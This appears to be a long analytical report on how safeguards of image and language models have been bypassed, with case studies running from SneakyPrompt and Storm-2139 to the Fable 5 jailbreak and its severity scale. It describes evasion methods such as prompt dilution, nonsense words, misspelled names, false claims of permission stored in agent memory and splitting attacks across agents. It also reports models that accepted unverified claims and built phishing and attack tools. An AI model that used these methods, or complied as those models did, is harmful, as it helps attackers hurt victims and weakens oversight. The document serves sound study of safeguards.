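The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of candidates and looking for matches. They matched 15 exactly and the other two very closely. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter let violence and gore through. Three further concepts, all describing children, made the filter stricter about sexual content but did nothing to stop violent pictures of children.

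Sexual pictures could also pass the filter if the user asked for a scene with many unrelated details, a method that Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, the forbidden concept were (1, 0) and the similarity threshold were 0.7. A picture with the embedding (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95, so the filter blocks it. A busier scene might have the embedding (3, 4). The forbidden part is still 3, but the similarity falls to 0.6, so the picture passes.

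The same crude comparison caused false positives. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

Prompt dilution takes some trial and error by hand. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for a description that passes the filter. Its black-box program replaces the words most likely to trigger the filter with made-up ones and sends the result to the generator. The program counts a blocked attempt as a failure and scores a returned picture by how well it fits the original description, then uses both kinds of result to choose the next attempt.

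Made-up words can get past an image generator's filter because the generator converts every string, even nonsense, into an embedding, and some nonsense lands close to a real word. In a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues added their own filter against cats and dogs to DALL·E 2, then found nonsense words that still made it draw them. A filter will miss such words if it doesn't interpret text as the generator does, just as a text filter misses a cipher that only the model can decode.

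These results are for prompts requesting sexual, violent or disturbing pictures. The bypass rate is apparently the share of prompts for which the search found a version that passed the filter and kept the original meaning.

| Filter | What it checks | Bypass rate | Rate when reusing the prompt | Average queries to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Picture, against 17 concepts | 100% | 69% | 9.5 |
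| Keyword list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 79% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Image classifier using CLIP | Picture | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | Not disclosed | 57% | 100% | 24.5 |

A prompt that passes a text filter will keep passing until the operator changes the filter. A filter that checks the generated picture may pass a prompt once and block it the next time, because the generator starts from random noise and produces a different picture each time. The 100% reuse rate on DALL·E 2 therefore suggests that its filter mainly checked the prompt. However, the reused prompts also produced pictures less like the intended ones.

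OpenAI later added more safeguards. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) lists five on DALL·E 3: refusals by ChatGPT, a list of banned words, automatic rewriting of prompts, a prompt classifier and an image classifier. In its tests, an attack that expressed forbidden scenes through metaphors did better against them than SneakyPrompt's method, though the comparison used only ten prompts per category. Attackers may not need software. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) studies attacks that take no technical expertise, which people on public message boards had been using for years.

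### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft Designer, a free image tool, to make such pictures of celebrities.

The social network analysis company Graphika found that 4chan users had competed daily for weeks to find words that got past the filters on Designer, DALL·E and similar services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). Each user could start from wording that had already worked for someone else, which gave them an advantage over a lone attacker.

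The input filter probably failed first. Know Your Meme, citing 404 Media, reports that users may have got past it by misspelling or breaking up Swift's name. An output filter that reliably recognised nudity would have blocked the pictures however users spelled the name, so Designer either had no output filter or had one that missed them, and the public accounts don't show which.

Microsoft said it was investigating and that people who repeatedly broke its rules could lose access. It also changed Designer, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the new protections included stronger filtering of text prompts, which suggests that the input filter was at least part of the problem. A stronger text filter would block the wording people were sharing, but contestants were already looking for new wording every day and could keep doing so.

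Microsoft had some warning. Almost four months earlier, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) described 4chan users abusing another Microsoft tool, Bing Image Creator, within days of its switch to DALL·E 3. Microsoft replied that it was putting "a range of guardrails and filters" in place.

The evidence that Designer made these pictures is good but circumstantial. Reporters found them in groups that used Designer, and Microsoft changed the tool after the reporters contacted the company. But OpenAI denied that the pictures were made with DALL·E, and Microsoft was still investigating, according to The Western Journal, which cited *The New York Times*. Some of the pictures may have come from other tools that the same people used.

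### A business built on stolen access

Microsoft gathered much firmer evidence about a group it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, its staff noticed somebody using a customer's API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's software, to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users made pictures with them. According to one anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers, a single access point had more than 3,500 users, but nobody seems to have confirmed this figure.

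Stolen keys let people into Azure OpenAI, whose customers Microsoft vets, but their requests still had to pass the filters. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Azure ran classifiers on both the prompt and the result, used lists of blocked terms, and automatically rewrote DALL·E prompts to make them safer, for instance if they mentioned public figures. The complaint alleges that the group designed its program, de3u, to prevent this rewriting and to tell users when the filter had rejected a prompt. In the laboratory, McKenzie and colleagues had found that a similar signal, which showed which layer had blocked an attempt, was very useful for defeating one filter at a time.

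In a May 2025 account of the case, Microsoft says users kept revising blocked prompts and shared what worked. Some described a celebrity's appearance when the filter rejected the name, or changed how they wrote a rejected harmful word, for example with subscripts. These methods are simpler than SneakyPrompt but also exploit the generator's ability to interpret wording that the filter doesn't recognise. Microsoft says it has since blocked both methods.

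The stolen keys also made monitoring less effective. Azure looks for customers whose requests repeatedly trigger its classifiers, warns them by email and may suspend them. When a key is stolen, the victim receives the warning and any suspension. The thief can switch to another key, which presumably has whatever filter settings its owner chose.

Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful, and their subjects included celebrities, other women and people of colour. But Microsoft also says in the complaint that three of the unnamed users don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules. They may have just wanted to use the service without paying, so a count of the group's customers would overstate the number of people getting past the filters.

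Microsoft sued in December 2024 in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members of the group began blaming one another. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

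All of these are allegations from Microsoft's complaint, and no court has tested them. Microsoft kept the prompts and pictures out of its public filings to avoid spreading them, so outsiders can't check which attempts got past which filter. But Microsoft does have direct evidence that the pictures came from Azure, which adds origin labels called Content Credentials to the images it makes. Investigators found these labels on many of the pictures they recovered, whereas reporters in the Swift case had to infer the tool from the habits of the people who used it. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of the company's legal actions, mentions the seizure of the group's websites but no final judgment.

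### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and they split the operation into smaller tasks.

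This attack bypassed Claude's refusal training. Most of the steps in a break-in, such as listing the programs running on a server, are also steps in an authorised test. Claude could judge whether a task was plausible work for a security company, but it couldn't check that the company existed or that the target had agreed to be tested. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers covered only weapons of mass destruction, so they weren't designed to stop this.

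Monitoring eventually detected the attackers. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Anthropic took ten days from detection to ban the accounts, notify the affected organisations and coordinate with the authorities. By then the attackers had got into some of their targets.

Anthropic is almost the only source for what happened. It had the full conversations, which are better evidence than a reporter could have gathered, but other researchers can't check how it interpreted them. The company had some reason to play the case down, since its product had helped the attackers, but also to play it up, since the story made Claude look capable and Anthropic look vigilant. The link to the Chinese state is harder to check than the method, and it matters less for judging the safeguards.

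### Prompts recovered from attackers' machines

A company can report only the misuse that it notices on its own service. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, instead used hackers' own records. Programming agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected logs and related files that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos calls the collection significant but gives no total, and presents its findings mostly as case studies.

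Talos concludes that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". Users often simply claimed to own the equipment, or called the job a bug bounty or a hacking competition. Others split the work over several sessions and files. One stored a claim of permission in the agent's long-term memory, so every new session began with it. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

One man asked a model for an email system that would message tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The messages would look like updates to the recipients' accounts on a website called Tubely. The model correctly called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and objected that many of the people had never joined the site. He replied that about 50 million people had been members. Because of this one unverified claim, the model dropped its objection and made up a harmless explanation for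 file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

In another case, a user with little programming skill said he was testing his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The model asked some questions and then built the tool. It repeatedly refused to continue only later, when nearly 2,000 Android televisions appeared to be under his control and he already had the basic software.

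The most thorough use of task splitting was Hephaestus, a system whose operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral verbs instead of obviously hostile ones. Talos found signs of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no refusals. Li and colleagues had described splitting a harmful program across sessions but had not measured how often this worked. Hephaestus shows that splitting can work in practice, but a few case studies are not enough to estimate a success rate.

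Some of the logs contain firm refusals. One model told a user that testing a company's systems without permission would break US computer crime law and asked for written proof of the arrangement. In 64 sessions by a Brazilian user, the model refused to attack a live website or build a form for stealing passwords, but elsewhere it accepted short statements such as "it's my own site" and went ahead with active attacks. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by trying again with a different request.

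A refusal also has limited value if another model will do the job. When a model refused to help a Spanish-speaking user find flaws in an app on Telegram, he switched to an uncensored model. The refusal only delayed him, and his agent went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

Talos groups refusal training and filters together as "guardrails", so its post doesn't show which of them failed. A claim of permission is an argument aimed at the model, which suggests that the outcome depended mostly on refusal training. Since the tasks were ordinary programming and security work, a content filter would also have needed information about who owned the target to recognize the misuse.

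Some apparent bypasses may have been legitimate requests. Talos found one researcher working for a real bug bounty programme, with written limits on what he could test and more than 40 recorded findings, and the model was right to help him. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had invented one to get the model's help.

Readers of the logs can also overestimate what the AI achieved. The Brazilian user's password attack made about 1.9 million guesses without a successful login. In a case involving hundreds of computers hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, Talos found AI in use throughout the operator's systems, but found nothing in the conversations linking it to building or spreading the mining software.

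### What the known cases miss

Talos found no sophisticated disguises in the exposed logs, which is good evidence that many attackers don't need them. But people careless enough to leave their logs exposed may also prefer simple methods. Attackers who use ciphers or computed suffixes probably take more trouble to hide the evidence, so Talos could have missed them.

The other cases also came to light for particular reasons. The Swift pictures went viral, Storm-2139 used other people's keys, and the espionage campaign was large enough for Anthropic to notice. A person who gets one forbidden answer and keeps it private leaves nothing for a reporter or a court to find. The provider may have a record of the conversation, but it has no particular reason to check it if its classifiers missed both the request and the answer.

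The number of known cases is a poor measure of how safeguards are changing, because it also depends on how many bypasses are detected. If a company suffers 1,000 bypasses in a year and detects 1% of them, it knows of 10. If better safeguards cut the total to 100 the next year and better monitoring detects 20% of those, it knows of 20. Known cases have doubled although actual bypasses have fallen by 90%. Known cases can also fall while actual bypasses rise, if attackers learn to avoid detection or the company stops looking.

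Failed attempts are also missing, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate like those in laboratory studies. If 50 people told a model that they owned a server and it accepted the claim from ten, the interesting logs would come from those ten. Talos did report refusals, which makes its post more informative than a list of successes, but it doesn't say how often they occurred. Talos is also part of a company that sells security products, and it advises customers to prepare for more attacks of this kind.

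### Grok and the missing filter

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking xAI's chatbot Grok to put them in bikinis or underwear. Grok edited the photographs and posted the results publicly, without the victims' consent. The harm was similar to that of the Designer and Storm-2139 pictures.

Most users asked Grok for the pictures in plain language, in public, and it complied. By contrast, 4chan users had spent weeks looking for words that Designer's filter would miss, and Storm-2139's customers had used special software and stolen keys. For the ordinary requests, Grok either had no filter against this kind of picture or had one that xAI had set to allow it. The pictures alone can't show which, but in either case these requests didn't bypass a filter.

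Some users reportedly went further and bypassed a safeguard by rewording requests to get more explicit pictures than Grok would produce when asked directly. These cases were a smaller part of the scandal, which grew so large because the basic request worked for anyone.

xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures and made them easier to identify, but left subscribers free to ask for the same thing. In mid-January 2026, after Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, X announced that it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. From then on, a user who got such a picture by rewording the request would be bypassing a filter. A week earlier, the same picture would have required only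 a plain request.

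## The severity of a jailbreak and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Grok pictures did serious harm, although most of them required no bypass. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a major AI model, within a day of hearing that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of its safeguards. The model went offline, even though the bypass may have done no harm. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could have produced everything the researchers obtained. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the jailbreak's severity, or how much danger it added, and the industry had no agreed way to measure this.

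### From release to suspension in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber defence programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told users when this happened. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

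Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, it called officials to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

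The formal order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

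On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

### What the bypass obtained

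Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had sent her for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

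Anthropic's description makes the results sound somewhat more serious. It says that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack the patch should stop. Running that script on the unpatched program demonstrates the attack.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

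If those tests are right, the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but the tests don't establish what the same approach could have found in harder code. Known and planted flaws let researchers check a model's answers, but they don't show whether it would find a flaw that nobody knew about. If the rewording had also worked on a difficult program, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" covers only the results of these tests. Nobody has published evidence that the technique would have exposed more.

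It is also unclear which safeguard failed. Fable 5's classifiers normally send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so the first refusal may have come from the model's own training. But Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which suggests the existing ones had let the second request through.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris says it was not. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), she described the result as "the model working as intended". Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, which she calls the most valuable thing AI can do for them. She argues that Anthropic can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

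She told the magazine that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Still, Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. Other security professionals joined her in an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls, but she said they had not read the report, so their signatures show how much defenders valued the model but add no evidence about the bypass.

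Fable 5 refused when the researchers openly asked it to look for flaws, but in effect looked for them when asked for repairs. This counts as a jailbreak if the safeguard was meant to block both requests. Moussouris argues that it should have blocked neither. The programmer who wants to test a repair to her own server is in the same position as the researchers. The dispute is about which requests Anthropic should have blocked.

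In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" at most. The company complied with the order but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It predicted that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of advanced models. However, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

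The government was more concerned about the model's capabilities than about the particular answers the jailbreak produced. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat, because none surpassed the level of Mythos. On that view, it did not matter that Haiku could reproduce the demonstration, because Amazon had shown that the safeguard on an exceptionally dangerous model could fail. CyberScoop reports that officials expected more serious jailbreaks to follow. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

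This argument has some merit, since a safeguard that fails against a simple rewording may well fail elsewhere. But it would apply to nearly every safeguard on a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic had said at launch that it could probably never prevent all jailbreaks, and a source close to the company said the government had not objected to the release. If any bypass justifies a suspension, the decision to suspend a model depends on whether someone happens to report a bypass.

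An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. A news report reproduced by techyes says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the findings with the government.

Amazon has not published its report, so outsiders can't tell what the prompts were, how many attempts they took or which flaws the models found. The government has not published a technical case for the order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The number of jailbreaks is also uncertain. CNAS writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one. The other companies may have found something separate, or they may have called about Amazon's report.

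### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on the claim that the bypass reached only its "safety margin", the harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
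| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin causes some false positives |

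The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Suppose a classifier scores the apparent danger of requests from 0 to 1, and harmful ones score at least 0.8. With the threshold at 0.8, a disguise that lowers the score by 0.2 gets a request scoring 0.9 past the filter. With the threshold at 0.4, the filter still blocks that request at its disguised score of 0.7. The disguise now works only for milder requests, such as one that drops from 0.5 to 0.3, so a user who bypasses the filter gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that the filter also blocks every undisguised request scoring between 0.4 and 0.8.

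Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes the ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing a particular kind of exploit. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. By June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including Amazon's.

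The categories are hard to apply to the search for software flaws, because whether a search counts as high-risk or low-risk depends on whether other models could have found the same flaw. When a user asks a model to check a program, an input filter can't predict how obscure the program's flaws will be. An output filter can examine the flaw, but would still have to estimate whether a weaker model could find it. The boundary between the categories also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

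Anthropic both sets the boundary and decides which side of it a reported bypass falls on. Its verdict on Amazon's report may still be right, and Moussouris reached a similar one, but an outsider would need the report to check the verdict.

### The repair and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers it misses may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's own wording is safer to rely on. The figure covers only one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against an attacker who kept changing the wording.

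The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had judged inadequate on June 12.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It hasn't given a rate, so outsiders can't weigh these false positives against the classifier's benefit. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this coding and debugging every day. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can turn to foreign and open models. She also expects other American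 companies to make their filters stricter to avoid similar orders.

The repair makes little sense as a way to keep attackers from learning about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer. The repair makes more sense as protection against attackers using the same wording on harder code, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter, though it also denies defenders that ability.

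### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On June 30, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging jailbreaks, and it soon expanded them into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

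| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
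| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain, which security researchers call uplift, is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak can be simple to use and still give an expert hacker nothing, or it can help an expert a great deal but only after days of careful prompting. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad.

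The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgment to raise that level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a flaw in the model that will take a long time to repair, a dangerous combination with other known jailbreaks, and a single answer that is serious enough by itself. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

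Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, which is free logging software used by many Java programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's three scenarios, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large because the attacker has a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knows to defend. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But an assessor could raise the final level, since the draft lists a new, critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an answer that is serious by itself.

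In the third scenario, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, however easy or widely known the jailbreak is. The three scenarios differ only in the alternatives available to the attacker, since the model does the same thing in each.

Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0 under Anthropic's tests, because other models could do everything in the report. An assessor who shared the government's worry would ask what else the technique could unlock, and might assign a much higher level. The scale doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it suggests an experiment in which testers use the technique on code containing flaws that only Fable 5 can find. If Fable 5 found the flaws, the capability gain would be real, and if the classifiers stopped it, Anthropic would have much better evidence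 for its position.

### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to the June outline, supports a common scale but objects to its ownership by the companies drafting it, because they sell the models it would be used to rate. Their credibility would suffer, as software makers' would if they ran the scoring system for flaws in their own products. The rule against lowering a provisional level limits how far a company could play down a finding. But the company can still affect the result when it scores the capability gain, since a score of zero ends the assessment.

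The article suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and government agencies are also members, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

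Another objection is that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. The article draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used those ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, although the ratings don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the ratings with a decision process that accounts for these factors. A company that treated a CJS level as a complete measure of its own risk would repeat the mistake of relying on a rating without considering its circumstances.

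Another problem is that capability gain compares the jailbroken model with what attackers can already use, including other companies' models. If three companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one adds little because the attacker could use the other two. Each company can then truthfully report a low severity, even though the three models together may have made attacks much easier. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, which is useful for deciding what to repair first but doesn't show whether the overall risk is acceptable.

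Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. In an invented example, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 2 for discoverability has the same total as one that scores 2, 2, 1 and 1, although the second gives an attacker more. This is defensible if the scores work like logarithms, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, and a modest gain available to thousands of people can do as much harm as a large one available to a few. However, two jailbreaks at the same level may call for different responses.

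CNAS proposes that the government judge severity. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and only then choose a response, from an ordinary repair to cutting off public access. The proposal has four axes of severity. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, describes whether a jailbreak works for one question, through a conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.

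This process would have helped in June, because officials would have compared Fable 5 with other models before issuing an order. But a government can have interests of its own. Axios describes a long-running battle between the Trump administration and Anthropic over how Anthropic's models may be used. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". If the government ran the process, it would need to publish its reasons just as much as the companies would if they ran it.

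### Other claims against Fable 5

Soon after Fable 5's release on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny described using several AI agents to write the prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with the model's purported system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that the method had got the model past its refusals but had not jailbroken the safety systems, because the classifiers were separate and still working. The spokesperson also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

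Anthropic uses "jailbreak" narrowly here. In the ordinary sense, overcoming a model's refusals is a jailbreak, and most of the 2023 studies measured only that. The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is still sound, and where another model gave the answer, the classifiers may have redirected the request to it. The leaked system prompt is irrelevant to severity, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. But outsiders can judge the dispute only from a selection of screenshots and Anthropic's own review.

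The UK AI Security Institute produced more worrying evidence before the launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak during a brief test, but CNAS, citing the technical documentation for Fable 5, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic still wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if it lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The statements are compatible if the institute's method covered too few kinds of request to meet that definition, or needed adapting to each one.

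Researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a website that handles reports of security flaws. Anthropic promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to begin countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It made no comparable promise about how quickly it would fix less severe ones.

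A complaint from December 2026 concerns a less severe case. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report in Greek, describes a researcher who found seven ways to jailbreak language models and obtained instructions for petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. The article it links to is by Dave Kuszmar, according to AInauten. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He says he reported them and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market launch, he tried one again with the same prompts, and it worked. He says Anthropic has not answered his reports.

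The method, called Inception, had been public for a year and a half. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), an official warning published that April, describes it as an imaginary scenario that leads to a second one, in which the model acts as if it had no safeguards. Inception is a form of role-play, so it mainly targets refusal training.

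The Greek report doesn't identify the Claude model he tested, so his result can't be counted as a bypass of Fable 5. It also doesn't include a reply from Anthropic, which may have used "resolved" to mean only that it had closed the file. A jailbreak that yields a recipe for a petrol bomb adds little to what a search engine offers, and it falls outside the CJS scale, which covers only cyberattacks. But if the same prompts did work again, the failure was basic, because a list of known attack texts would have caught them. Anthropic took less than three weeks to fix the problem Amazon had found, while the government was keeping the company's most capable models offline.

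## The argument that output filtering must fail

Anthropic doubts that it can ever prevent every jailbreak, and some computer scientists argue from first principles that no developer can. Their case has four premises:

1. A capable model can read and write harmful content in forms that a filter doesn't recognise.
2. A filter has to be cheaper to run than the model it guards.
3. An attacker can combine harmless-looking parts into a harmful whole.
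4. An attacker can keep trying.

If all four premises hold, some harmful content will get through. The argument doesn't establish how much, or how hard an attacker would have to work. Some of the premises have mathematical proofs, but the proofs depend on conditions that real filters may not meet.

### Harmful text that a filter can't recognise

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. A program can check exactly whether a text contains a word from a list of slurs. Checking whether a text explains how to commit a crime is much harder, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can do it perfectly.

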